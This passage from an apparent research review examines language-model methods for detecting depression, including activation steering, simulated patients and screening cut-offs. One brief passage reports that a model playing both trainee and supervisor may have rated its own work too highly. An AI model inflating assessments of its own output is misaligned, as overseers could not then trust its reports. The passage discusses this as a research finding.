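Small changes in a passage can change its coefficients a lot because the three vectors are almost parallel. Suppose there are only two vectors, (10, 1) and (10, −1), and a passage has the average (10, 0.5). Its coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25. If a few different words change the average to (10, 1.5), the coefficients become 1.25 and −0.25. The average has moved by only about a tenth of its length, but the second symptom's coefficient has gone from positive to negative.

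The condition number of *G*, which measures this sensitivity, is 100 in the example and 14,611.6 in the study. Using the pseudoinverse does not reduce the sensitivity, although Zhu and colleagues say that it deals with the problem. As they note, the pseudoinverse equals the ordinary inverse whenever one exists, and *G* has an inverse here because the vectors are not exactly parallel.

For the main test, the team used 423 new passages, 141 for each group of symptoms. The table gives the median coefficients.

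| Passages about | Mood coefficient | Bodily coefficient | Suicidality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Bodily symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the matching passages have the highest median in each column. This suggests that the activations carry information about which symptom a passage describes. But the highest median in each row is for suicidality, so someone who read the coefficients as a symptom profile would conclude that a typical passage about poor sleep or appetite is mainly about suicide. A threshold of 0.9 on the suicidality coefficient would flag about three quarters of the passages on suicidality and also about half of those on bodily symptoms.

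### A text about depression or a depressed writer?

Zhu and colleagues also built a single vector for depression as a whole:

v(depression) = (v(mood) + v(bodily) + v(suicidality)) / 3 − v(positive)

The last term is the average for nine uplifting excerpts from sources including Tolstoy, classical Chinese poetry and the US Constitution. A passage's score is the cosine similarity between its average and this vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

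The 423 passages about depression tended to score higher than 423 short descriptions of happy moments, with an AUC of 0.789. But the two groups overlapped heavily, with medians of 0.229 and 0.218, and Zhu and colleagues say the score can't reliably classify a single passage. The highest-scoring happy moment was "Their sore throat cleared up", which is good news but mentions a symptom.

The test did not require the model to recognise a depressed person. Of the 423 passages about depression, 172 came from the *Handbook of Depression*, a textbook. One of them reads, after editing, "They exhibit cognitive deficits and biased processing of emotional material." A high score for that sentence correctly reflects its subject but is not evidence about the mental health of the psychologist who wrote it. Another 57 came from *Darkness Visible*, William Styron's memoir of his own depression, and 194 from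 Reddit posts that a psychologist had labelled by symptom. These are closer to the text a screening tool would process, but the team did not compare them with posts on the same subjects by people who weren't depressed.

In a pilot, descriptions from one source stood apart from the rest merely because they were bullet points. To remove such differences, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every passage in the third person, and then checked the results. This was sensible, but it turned every "I" into "they", and in the Facebook study by Rai and colleagues, frequent use of "I" and "me" was one of the signs of more severe depression among White participants. The rewriting also deleted the questionnaires' severity ratings, so "absent", "occasional" and "frequent" early waking became one description of early waking. The vectors therefore represent kinds of symptoms, and a larger coefficient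 need not mean a more severe symptom.

The depression vector may partly measure negative feeling in general. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the main directions for depression, general sentiment and political leaning in five models. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical directions), depression overlapped with sentiment by 0.22 to 0.33 and with political leaning by 0.04 to 0.18. Contrasting depression with happy moments can't distinguish it from other negative feeling, such as the anger in a bad restaurant review. A better test would include such reviews, a nurse's notes about a depressed patient, and a depressed person's messages about something else.

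### Severity in people's own answers

*Objective quantification of mood states using large language models* (Onysk and Huys, 2025), a study from University College London, used texts from people whose symptoms the researchers had also measured. The first version had 422 participants and a 2026 revision had 704, all recruited online. Participants wrote answers to eight open questions, one for each of the first eight PHQ-9 items, and filled in the PHQ-9 itself. The researchers left out an open question about suicidal thoughts.

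They gave the model one open question, the participant's answer and the matching PHQ-9 item, and asked for a letter from A ("not at all") to D ("nearly every day"). They drew 50 responses from the probabilities of the four letters and averaged them. In the first version, these averages correlated with participants' own ratings at 0.52 to 0.84, depending on the question. This is the favourable "mirror" situation that Li and colleagues describe, because the open question asked about the same symptom that the model had to rate.

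Even so, the model rated people without a symptom too high and people with severe symptoms too low. Onysk and Huys suggest that the first error occurs because people who have no problem with something often don't say so outright. In the first version, the overrating shrank when the model was given all eight answers at once, and its PHQ-9 totals then correlated at 0.84 with the real ones.

The first version also tested whether activations contain information that the questionnaire misses. The researchers predicted each person's rating for suicidal thoughts from the model's activations for the other eight answers, and the predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.50. Predictions from the person's other eight PHQ-9 ratings did better, with a correlation of 0.60. Onysk and Huys suggest that some false positives might be people who were hiding suicidal thoughts. That is possible, but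 without a follow-up interview, no one can tell a concealed case from a prediction error.

### Pushing the answers up and down

In the revised version, Onysk and Huys went on to change the activations. They trained a small additional network, a supervised sparse autoencoder, on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B. It converts a person's activations into a set of features, then uses these to reconstruct the original activations and predict the nine PHQ-9 ratings. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction, in each rating and in their total. It also penalises large feature values, which keeps most of them at zero.

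Because the network works in both directions, the researchers could ask what the activations would look like if one symptom were worse:

1. They choose an item, such as sleep, and look for the smallest change in the features that raises its predicted rating by one standard deviation and leaves the other eight ratings alone.
2. They convert the changed features back into activations. This gives a target, *t*.
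3. Just before the model picks its letter, they take its current activations, *h*, and remove from *t* the part that points along *h*. What remains is the vector *v*.
4. They add this vector with a strength γ, at one layer after another:

h(new) = h + γ v

If *h* and *t* point in broadly opposite directions, the researchers first reverse *h*. A positive γ moves the activations towards the more severe state, and a negative γ moves them away from it. The researchers left the participants' own words unchanged throughout. They tried eight values of γ between −1.5 and 1.5 on one group of participants, and 1.5 and −0.25 changed the model's questionnaire answers most reliably. On held-out participants, 1.5 made the answers more severe and −0.25 made them less severe.

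This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's answers rather than merely correlating with them. But the researchers chose the strengths 1.5 and −0.25 for the size and reliability of their effects, and neither corresponds to a known severity of depression.

### Steering a model that sees too many symptoms

In *Navigating through the hidden embedding space*, Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues (2025) argue that small models have a "cautious bias", meaning that they find symptoms in ambiguous text because missing one seems worse than wrongly reporting one. They tried to correct this bias in Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card.

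Their first task was to decide whether a Reddit post is relevant to a given item of the BDI-II. "I've been so sad over the past few years" is relevant to the item on sadness, and a post about a friend who feels down is not. For each training post, the researchers recorded the activations halfway through the model, once with the correct answer attached and once with the wrong one. The steering vector for an item is the difference between the two averages:

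v = average(correct answers) − average(wrong answers)

When the model judges a new post, they add the vector to the activations of the last token:

h(new) = h + λ v

They choose the strength λ separately for each of the 21 items, on posts not used to build the vector. They pick the λ that brings accuracy on "positives" closest to 99%.

On the test posts, the unsteered model correctly identified 849 relevant posts and 4,345 non-relevant ones. With the chosen steering strengths, it correctly identified 830 and 5,136. Judging by the size of the dataset, the test set had about 990 relevant and 7,640 non-relevant posts, so steering raised the model's accuracy on non-relevant posts from about 57% to 67%, while it missed only 19 more relevant ones. This improvement is useful, but the steered model still labelled about 2,500 non-relevant posts as relevant. Only about a quarter of the posts it labelled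 relevant were correct, compared with a fifth before.

It is unclear how the rule produced this improvement. Ravenda and colleagues describe it as a way to recover positives that the model misses. If "positives" are relevant posts, the rule favours whatever makes the model answer "relevant" more often, the bias they set out to correct. Negative strengths have that effect. The number of correctly recognised non-relevant posts fell to 2,394 at −1 and to 1,167 at −2. The chosen strengths worked in the opposite direction and left accuracy on relevant posts at about 84%, far below the 99% target.

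Elsewhere, though, Ravenda and colleagues use "positive" for a correct answer to either kind of post, which would make the target overall accuracy. Almost nine in ten posts are non-relevant, so a model could reach high accuracy by hardly ever answering "relevant". Strengths of 1 and 2 make the model give that answer less often, and it recognises only 696 and 322 of the relevant posts, respectively. Neither reading explains why the rule should lead to the moderate strengths that worked. Anyone applying the rule to another questionnaire should check both kinds of error and not rely on the 99% target.

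A simpler explanation of the gain is that the vector mostly encodes the answer "non-relevant". If the training posts were as imbalanced as the whole dataset, most correct answers were "non-relevant" and most wrong ones were "relevant", so the difference between the averages would largely capture the difference between those two answers. Raising the probability threshold for counting a post as relevant might then have worked just as well. Ravenda and colleagues don't report that comparison.

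They also used the vectors when the model filled in the whole BDI-II for 80 Reddit users from the eRisk competition. The steered model put 39 users (49%) in the right severity band, which was better than the unsteered model and about as good as some much larger ones. But 34 users had severe depression, so rating everyone "severe" would have been right for 43%. The steered model chose the right answer to an individual item about a third of the time, and its total scores were off by an average of about 10 points out of 63.

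### The same diary on both sides of the cut-off

A model small enough to calculate by hand makes the effect of the strength easy to follow. Suppose it represents a diary by two numbers, h = (4, 1), and computes the PHQ-9 total as twice the first number plus the second:

2 × 4 + 1 = 9

The diarist is just under the cut-off of 10. The operator now adds the steering vector v = (1, 0) with strength λ, so the total becomes

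2 × (4 + λ) + 1 = 9 + 2λ

Four other people use the same service, and their totals without steering are 5, 8, 12 and 17. The operator applies the same steering strength to everyone.

| Strength λ | The diarist's total | The diarist | People flagged, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 6 | not flagged | 1 |
| 0 | 9 | not flagged | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | flagged | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | flagged | 4 |

The five people's texts and the cut-off of 10 are the same in all four settings, and the people are always ranked in the same order. A company could therefore truthfully publish one AUC for all four settings, even though the number of people it flags varies from one to four.

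In a real model, the later layers transform whatever the operator adds, so the shift varies from text to text and people's ranking can change. The strengths at which answers flip are also harder to predict. But experiments by Onysk and Huys and by Ravenda and colleagues confirm that changing the strength alone can change the model's answer about a fixed text.

### Who chooses the strength

Whoever runs the model can then choose the steering strength, and the person who wrote the diary can't see that setting. They might receive a total of 11 on the 0–27 scale and have no way to tell that it would have been 9 without steering. An operator paid for each referral has a reason to increase the strength, while a clinic with a long waiting list has a reason to reduce it. An engineer could also inflate scores by accident, by tuning the strength mostly on patients with severe depression and leaving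 it too high for the general public.

Prompts raise the same problem, as with Lin's instruction to rate unmentioned symptoms "Not at all". An auditor can read a prompt and object to it, but a steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers, and its label may not describe what it does. To check a system that uses one, the auditor could run a fixed set of texts with known questionnaire totals through the live system every month, and also ask for each score with the steering switched off.

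One argument for steering is that training has already given the unsteered model a tendency to score high or low, and nobody chose that tendency with patients in mind. The unsteered Llama model wrongly labeled about 3,300 non-relevant posts as relevant, so leaving it unsteered would have done little to protect people. Steering can also be documented and reversed. The operator can record the vector, layer and strength with every score, and can set the strength to zero to recover the original model. Fine-tuning may change billions of parameters at once, and no single one accounts for a change in someone's score.

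How much steering helps depends on the kind of error. A uniform shift can correct a model that scores everyone too high, but not the pattern that Onysk and Huys found, because lowering all scores would help people without symptoms while making the underrating of severe cases worse. When a uniform shift is enough, subtracting 2 points from the total has the same effect, and any patient could understand it. Steering is more promising for specific mistakes, such as attributing a friend's sadness to the writer, provided that the vector represents the difference between the writer's feelings and someone else's.

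Developers can test part of this before they use a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined vectors built from average differences, the method that Ravenda and colleagues use. Steering worked better when the differences for individual training examples pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of examples were clearly separate along the resulting line. If the groups overlap, steering has less consistent effects. A developer who reports both checks and the errors at each level of severity gives a clinician much more information than the word "calibrated" does.

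### Effects on people who read or hear depressive text

Steering can also change what a model writes, and researchers use it to build simulated patients. This use also involves the people who read the output. In a second experiment, Onysk and Huys studied how low-mood and high-mood stories affect people. The 553 participants heard diaries in one of the two moods, recreated them and then continued them. For about half of the participants, the task was autobiographical.

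The diaries shifted people's mood and the emotional tone of the words they recalled in a memory task, which they had done twice beforehand for comparison. The effect on a rating of symptoms over the previous two weeks was much weaker, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups were not perfectly matched, with average PHQ-9 totals of 12.5 and 12.9 in the two low-mood groups and 11.2 and 12.1 in the two high-mood groups.

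The effect on the two-week rating should be weak, since an hour with a sad diary can't change how someone slept last week. If the effect is real, people's current mood affects how they remember the past two weeks. A chatbot that had just made someone gloomier could then raise the PHQ-9 total they report, and a model trained on such totals would learn partly from the chatbot's influence.

The changes in mood are better supported, though participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. Onysk and Huys included a check for this, and the memory task also helps because people are less likely to adjust the words they recall to please an experimenter. No group heard a neutral diary, so a difference between the groups could mean that low-mood diaries made people feel worse, high-mood diaries made them feel better, or both. The experiment also can't show how long the effects last or how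 talking to a gloomy chatbot every night would affect someone. However, average PHQ-9 totals were 11 to 13, so many participants had at least moderate symptoms, as would many users of a mental-health chatbot.

An operator can produce depressive text without steering. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had a judge model compare steered and unsteered responses for how strongly they expressed depression. Adding an average-difference vector won only 13.7% of the comparisons, while instructing the model to express more depression won 90.6%. Their more elaborate steering methods won about half. Restricting access to activations would therefore do little to keep depressive output away from vulnerable readers. A company that offers a chatbot to people with depression would learn more by asking users how they feel before and after conversations, and comparing the answers whenever it changes the prompt,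 the model or the steering.

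## Simulating patients with chosen symptoms

A simulated patient is a language model set up to talk, or answer questionnaires, as a person with given symptoms would. Counselling trainees practise on simulated patients so that their early mistakes don't hurt anyone. Developers use them to test therapy chatbots and interview systems, and to write conversations for training other models. Some researchers also want to use them in place of human participants in studies. Each use relies on simulated patients resembling real ones, but in different respects.

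### Setting the severity

The simplest method is to prompt a language model. *The Average Patient* used lines such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression." A prompt like this doesn't specify which symptoms the patient has, so they depend on the model.

A profile can specify more about a simulated patient before the interview begins. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn psychiatric case records into profiles. Each profile lists facts about the patient and when to reveal them, so the patient may volunteer one fact but mention another only if the interviewer asks directly. Two psychology experts interviewed two versions of 30 simulated patients, one with a profile and one with only the raw case record. They rated the quality of the profile versions 4.50 out of 5 on average, compared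 with 3.83 for the raw-record versions. Patients revealed too much in 3 of the interviews with profiles and 11 of those without.

The third method is steering. *Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces StsPatient, which simulates people with cognitive impairment by adding a steering vector for a problem such as poor memory or attention. To simulate worse impairment, it adds the same vector more often. At a severity of 0.3, it has a 30% chance of steering each token, and at 0.9 the chance is 90%.

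Human evaluators who read three StsPatient dialogues usually put them in the intended order of severity, with an average agreement of 0.92 out of 1. The evaluators were volunteers from the researchers' own group and their colleagues, and a language model wrote the examples used to build the vectors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that the severity setting does not translate directly into scores on clinical tests. A course could use StsPatient for easier and harder practice sessions, but nobody has shown that a simulated patient at a setting of 0.3 resembles a person with mild impairment.

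### Two answer sheets with a total of 12

A plausible total score is weak evidence that a simulated patient is realistic, as these two invented PHQ-9 answer sheets show.

| PHQ-9 item | Spread-out sheet | Concentrated sheet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest or pleasure | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Down, depressed, hopeless | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sleep | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Appetite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
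| Feeling bad about oneself | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Concentration | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Slowed down or restless | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** | **12** |

The spread-out sheet lists all nine symptoms, most of them on only several days, while the concentrated sheet lists five, with normal sleep and eating. Only the concentrated sheet meets the questionnaire's rule for major depression, because it has five symptoms frequent enough to count and the spread-out sheet has four. Both sheets total 12 points, and the item-by-item differences between them also add up to 12.

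Suppose a simulator produces the spread-out sheet a hundred times, while a hundred real people each reach a total of 12 through their own combination of symptoms. Both groups have the same average total, but a trainee who meets all the simulated patients sees only one combination.

### How models fill in the questionnaires

*The Average Patient* compared simulated patients with real people who had the same total score. Seventeen models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, filled in eight questionnaires. Each prompt named one of four levels of severity, and half of the prompts also warned that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The real answers came from eight samples of people, including 41,714 adults in the United States who had filled in the PHQ-9.

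For PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, the models answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of the questions, while real people with the same totals did so for 10–15%. Apart from thoughts of death, the models reported every symptom on at least 99% of their answer sheets, while only about half to three fifths of real people did. Two sheets from real people differed from each other 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two sheets from the same model.

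The researchers think this happens because a model answers every question at the level the severity word suggests. "Moderate" suggests "more than half the days", which scores 2 on each of the nine questions, for a total of 18. By the same reasoning, mild depression gives 9 and severe depression gives 27.

| Severity in the prompt | PHQ-9 band for that severity | Total if every answer matches the word | Median total from the models |
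|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | – | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 27 | 25 |

For ten models, the researchers could also see the probability of each answer when they asked one question at a time. The most likely answer matched the severity word on 63–85% of the questions.

Any one of these answers may be a sensible guess, but together they contain little information beyond the word in the prompt. Real people with moderate depression often have some symptoms badly and others not at all, and a clinician has to find out which. A simulated patient with a middling amount of every symptom leaves the clinician nothing to find out. Most of the totals are also too high for the stated severity. "Moderate depression" could mean a diagnosis, which would justify a higher total, but two models that were told only about mild difficulties in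 daily life still scored above the mild band at least 94% of the time.

### People who pretend to be ill

Perhaps anyone who imitates a patient gives answers like these. The researchers checked this with data from an earlier study in which university students filled in a 20-item questionnaire on post-traumatic symptoms. Of these students, 69 had been injured, physically or psychologically, and another 39 were uninjured but had been told to fake an injury to get a tuition discount. The 17 models played both the injured students and those faking an injury.

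Students faking an injury answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference that could be chance. Models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often. So even people who were pretending left out many symptoms, as real patients do, while the models mostly didn't. When told to fake, 15 of the 17 models also raised their totals and chose "extremely" more often, but the students who faked had totals no higher than the injured students'.

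A statistical classifier could tell 16 of the 17 models from the injured students by their answers, but could not tell the fakers from the injured students. That result is less secure because the researchers had only 14 to 24 suitable injured students to compare with each model. The comparison also comes from a single study of one kind of symptom.

### Attempts to add variety

Prompting for more variety helps somewhat. With the one-line prompt, the typical model's answers had 16% of the variation found among real people with the same totals. Telling the model that people with the same severity differ a lot raised this to 29%, and showing it five real answer sheets raised it to 48%. Larger models were not reliably better, and none of the 52 combinations of model and reasoning setting tested went above 57%.

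The best remedy was to give the model a real person's PHQ-9 answers as private background and have it put them into words during an interview, rather than asking it to invent the symptoms. This restored half to two thirds of the variation.

One could object that a model given the same prompt 50 times has no reason to play 50 different people. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) accepts this point about a similar design. An earlier version of that audit reported that simulated patients vary too little, but Keough withdrew the result, explaining in the current version that repeated answers to one description can't be compared with the variation in a population.

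The stronger evidence in *The Average Patient* comes from a test in which the models used each of 400 client descriptions once. Between 43% and 68% of the resulting PHQ-9 answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97–98% for real people with the same total scores.

### Whole populations

The rest of Keough's audit covers average scores and how common different scores are. Four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, answered the PHQ-8 as members of 120 groups, each defined by a combination of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The prompts did not mention depression. Keough collected 28,800 responses and compared them with data from a large US health survey.

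In every group with survey figures, the simulated people scored too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on average. The largest gap was partly due to the low-income prompts also mentioning Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, whose members have higher scores. A fairer comparison reduced that gap from 5.5 to 4.2 points. The survey data end in 2018, and depression has become more common since, but the simulated scores are still at least 1.8 points too high in every group when compared with figures from 2021–2023.

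Among the simulated people who were not transgender, 18% scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of real adults. None of their 14,400 responses reached 20, although about one in 170 real adults scores that high. A service that used these models to plan its staffing would expect more than twice as many patients as it should, but would expect none with severe depression.

Keough told the models to answer according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group, which is almost the same as asking for an average person. But the models got the average person wrong too. Their most common total was 8, while the most common total among real adults is 0.

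The simulation also failed to reproduce some differences between groups. In the survey, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults on average. Two models made this gap smaller and the other two reversed it. Anyone who used such data to study health inequality could conclude that there was none.

These faults are hard for a clinician to see when reviewing simulated patients one by one. Among simulated patients with elevated scores, only 2.7% broke the rule that major depression must include low mood or loss of interest.

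### Eating disorders

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six models play five patients from published case reports and fill in an eating-disorder questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. The researchers could compare the simulated scores with the real patients' scores, which they had kept out of the prompts.

On average, the models scored 0.7 to 1.8 points too high. They came close for the most severe patient, whose real score was 5.25, but gave the mildest, whose real score was 2.64, between 4.1 and 5.4. The models distinguished between patients on behaviour such as dieting, but put worries about weight and body shape near the maximum for everyone. Haase and colleagues call this gap in the models' range a "missing middle".

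Cutting the case history down to a diagnosis, a few basic facts and the frequency of behaviours such as bingeing hardly changed the scores. The models seem to have relied more on the diagnosis than on the details of the individual patient. There were only five cases, but a general tendency to choose high numbers can't explain the result, because models told to play a healthy person scored near zero.

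### Conversations that improve too quickly

A simulated patient may talk differently from a real one, and questionnaires can't show this. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) used two existing simulators to have seven models play depressed patients, then compared the conversations with ones in which people spoke as the patient. The simulated patients wrote longer messages with a wider vocabulary, and they recovered much faster. By about their third message, many had moved from describing their problems to reflecting on them or reporting change. At every point in the first 16 messages, over 40% of the human speakers' messages were still about being stuck in a problem.

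Hoang and colleagues drew those human speakers from acted and crowd-sourced conversations because privacy rules make real therapy sessions hard to obtain. An actor may stay gloomy because the role requires it, so the comparison can't establish how quickly a real patient would improve. The language model that played the counsellor in the simulated sessions may also have contributed to the fast recoveries, though the results were similar with a second model as counsellor.

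Twenty mental health professionals judged pairs of simulated patients, and their preferences largely matched PSI-Bench's ranking. This supports using the benchmark to choose between simulators, but it is weaker evidence that the best simulator resembles a real patient.

### What trainees learn from a simulated patient

If simulated patients with depression have every symptom, or cheer up after a few kind sentences, trainees who practise on them might come to expect the same of real clients. The same experiment provides the best evidence both that simulated practice works and that trainees learn the wrong lessons from a simulated patient's flaws.

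In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 94 novice counsellors practised with simulated patients in a 75-minute online session. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise with or without feedback from a second language model, which pointed out strengths and suggested better replies.

The group with feedback improved by about a third of a standard deviation at asking questions and at reflecting back what the client had said, which is modest but respectable for such a short session. The group without feedback didn't improve at either skill, and its empathy scores fell by about half a standard deviation.

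Louie and colleagues attribute this to how the patients behaved. The patients were sceptical when counsellors offered solutions, and both groups learned to offer fewer. But the patients reacted in much the same way whether or not a counsellor showed empathy, so counsellors without feedback gradually stopped showing it.

Feedback can evidently make up for some of a simulated patient's faults. The study had no group that practised with human actors, and language models scored the counsellors' skills from transcripts, so it can't show how practice with simulated patients compares with ordinary role-play or whether the gains carry over to real clients. A course could reasonably add simulated practice with feedback to its existing training, but the results don't support practice without feedback.

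### Passing a test against unrealistic patients

Testing a tool on unrealistic simulated patients can hide its mistakes. In another experiment in *The Average Patient*, an automated interviewer spoke to simulated patients and a second model rated their symptoms. Some patients were given real symptom profiles, in which 18.8% of the symptoms were absent. With these patients, the system was right about whether a symptom was present 96–98% of the time, while always answering "present" would have been right 81% of the time. Patients given only a severity level had almost every symptom, so always answering "present" looked as good as using the system.

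The same patients made the system look worse at judging severity. It put 42–61% of the patients with real profiles in the right severity band, but only 20–26% of those whose prompt specified a severity, mainly because these patients described themselves as more ill than specified.

Thoughts of suicide are the most worrying case. When asked directly, 95–100% of the simulated patients with at least moderate depression said they had thought they would be better off dead. Ganesan and colleagues' essay study found that many real people with such thoughts don't bring them up. Testing a chatbot on simulated patients who disclose everything therefore doesn't show how well it responds to people who hold back.

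Content filters can distort such a test further. On one cloud platform, a filter removed the Llama model's answer to the question about suicidal thoughts in 79% of the interviews where the prompt gave only a severity. It also blocked replies that denied such thoughts if they repeated the question's wording. A developer who overlooked the missing answers could report a safety result based on the few the filter left.

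Mohammadi and colleagues tested their interview system on simulated patients and then on adult volunteers. Reviewers flagged a safety concern in 1 of the 23 reviewed interviews with simulated patients and in 3 of the 49 interviews with volunteers. Two of the three volunteer cases involved how the system handled a crisis. These numbers are too small to show that the simulation made the system look safer than it was, but the two concerns about crisis handling are reason enough not to rely on simulated patients alone.

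### Training and testing on simulated text

Suppose a model writes a thousand conversations with "moderately depressed" patients, and nearly all of them complain about sleep. A scoring system trained on these conversations learns that sleep complaints indicate moderate depression. It does very well on new conversations from the same model but underrates depression in real people who sleep soundly.

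*The Average Patient* measured the damage done by training on simulated data. Simple statistical models were trained on simulated PHQ-9 sheets to predict from the first eight answers whether a person reports thoughts of death or self-harm, then tested on real people. Among people whose first eight answers totaled 15 or more, the models predicted a risk of between 73% and 99%, but only 38.5–57.5% reported such thoughts. The models still ranked people by risk about as well as models trained on randomly chosen real data, and adjusting their predictions with data from 1,000 real people corrected most of the error. Simulated data can therefore be useful for training if the developer has real data to correct and test the result.

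The problem also affects the simulators. In *SSR*, Lan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wanted simulated patients to show self-stigma, the shame people feel when they apply society's prejudices about mental illness to themselves. They used GPT-5 to find lines in counselling dialogues where a patient seemed to feel this shame, and a related model to write the thoughts that might lie behind each line, such as "which probably means I'm weak too". They trained two smaller models to produce such thoughts before replying.

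GPT-5 also judged whether the trained models showed shame at the right moments, so some of the measured improvement may only show that the models learned what GPT-5 counts as self-stigma. Three people with graduate training in mental health or psychiatry provided a better check. In conversations meant to trigger shame, they rated the SSR patient about as authentic as the original dialogues, averaging 6.71 and 6.68 on a nine-point scale. But they rated its level of stigma at only 4.17, compared with 6.32 for the originals. Lan and colleagues warn that inaccurate portrayals could reinforce stereotypes or mislead trainees.

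*MyMentorLLM* (Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella, 2026) simulated 2,100 therapy sessions. In six of its seven set-ups, a single model played the patient, the trainee therapist and the supervisor. The prompt told the trainee to perform at the level of real learners, but in most set-ups the supervisor rated the trainee above that level. Either the model could not play a mediocre therapist or it rated its own work too highly, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

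### Privacy

Simulated patients have a privacy advantage, because a real therapy transcript can identify someone even without a name, through details about family, work or past events. Mohammadi and colleagues published the records of their simulated interviews but withheld the conversations with volunteers, so other researchers can check only the simulated interviews in full. Trainees can also repeat a difficult conversation with a simulated patient as often as they like, without a client having to relive it.

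The advantage depends on what data went into the simulator. The dialogues behind SSR include transcripts of real clinical sessions, which the researchers say were anonymised. Real data also tends to make simulations more realistic, as it did when models received people's PHQ-9 answers. Artificial profiles partly avoid this conflict. *The Average Patient* also fitted a statistical model to the survey answers and drew artificial profiles from it, and these gave interviews with similar variety. The artificial profiles do not reproduce how particular symptoms cluster in real people, so they suit interview practice better than research on symptoms.

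### What each use requires

A simulated patient for training counsellors needs to respond differently to good and bad technique, but it need not represent a population. Course designers should test whether it responds differently for every skill the course teaches. Trainees should also meet patients who lack some of the expected symptoms and patients who don't improve, and they need feedback on their replies. The final assessment should involve a human actor or supervised work with real clients.

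Testing a chatbot or interview system requires simulated patients whose symptoms are fixed in advance, item by item, so that the system can be scored on which symptoms are absent as well as present. Some of these patients should hide their most important symptoms. A different model from the one under test should play them, since a model may be unusually good at interpreting descriptions of distress written in its own style. Mohammadi and colleagues used the same model for both roles in their main experiments. A system that does well with simulated patients should still go through a supervised trial with people before release.

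Developers who train a scoring system on simulated text need to do the final test on data from real people in the group they intend to score. If the system outputs probabilities or severity bands, they need more real data to calibrate it.

Replacing research participants is the most demanding use of simulated patients, because a study may depend on the differences between people that models understate. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) reports that models given little information about people tend to reduce them to simplified types. Researchers can't know whether a simulated sample gives the right answer to a new question unless they also ask real people. They can still use simulated samples to try out a draft questionnaire or test their analysis code.

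Simulated respondents can also enter studies meant for real people, and *The threat of synthetic respondents extends to clinical mental health screning* warns that they endanger research that recruits online. One way to detect them is by how uniform their answers are. In *The Average Patient*, a flexible classifier separated models' PHQ-9 and GAD-7 answers from real ones with an AUC of at least 0.94 when the models had invented their own symptoms. The same classifier could not distinguish real answers from the artificial profiles, and anyone could give a model such a profile to copy.

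## Using scores to screen people: false alarms, missed cases and harms

The operator of a screening system picks a cut-off score, flags everyone whose score reaches it, and acts on the flag, for example by sending a message or booking an assessment. The share of flags that are correct depends on the model's accuracy and on how common the condition is among the people it scores.

With a cut-off of 10, the model that Tieleman and colleagues trained on Ash conversations had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 64%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 people from a general population, 100 of whom are depressed, and to 1,000 people seeking help, 800 of whom are depressed.

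| | General population | Help-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 92 | 736 |
| Depressed and missed | 8 | 64 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 324 | 72 |
| Not depressed and not flagged | 576 | 128 |
| **Share of flagged people who are depressed** | **22%** | **91%** |
| **Share of unflagged people who are depressed** | **1%** | **33%** |

In the general population, the model wrongly flags 36% of the 900 people who are not depressed. That is 324 false alarms, more than three for every correct flag. Among the help-seekers, only 200 people are not depressed, so there can be fewer false alarms, but a third of the people the model doesn't flag are depressed.

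The same calculation works for any group if one uses odds, the number of cases for each non-case:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

A flag from the Ash model multiplies the odds of depression by 0.92 / 0.36 ≈ 2.6. In the general population, where about 100 people have depression for every 900 who don't, a flag raises a person's odds from 0.11 to about 0.28, which is a 22% chance of depression.

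In these examples, "depressed" only means a PHQ-9 total of at least 10. In the study by Kroenke and colleagues, about a third of the patients who scored that high had no depressive disorder, so some of the 92 people correctly flagged would also be assessed and found not to have one.

### Moving the cut-off

The operator can change the cutoff at which an estimate triggers a flag without retraining the model. Tieleman and colleagues published how many people in each severity band received which estimates, and these counts show roughly what would happen at different cutoffs in the general population of 1,000. The row for a cutoff of 10 uses the sensitivity and specificity they reported.

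| Flag at an estimate of | Depressed people flagged | Depressed people missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 889 | 10% |
| 10 | 92 | 8 | 324 | 22% |
| 15 | 64 | 36 | 65 | 50% |
| 20 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 100% |

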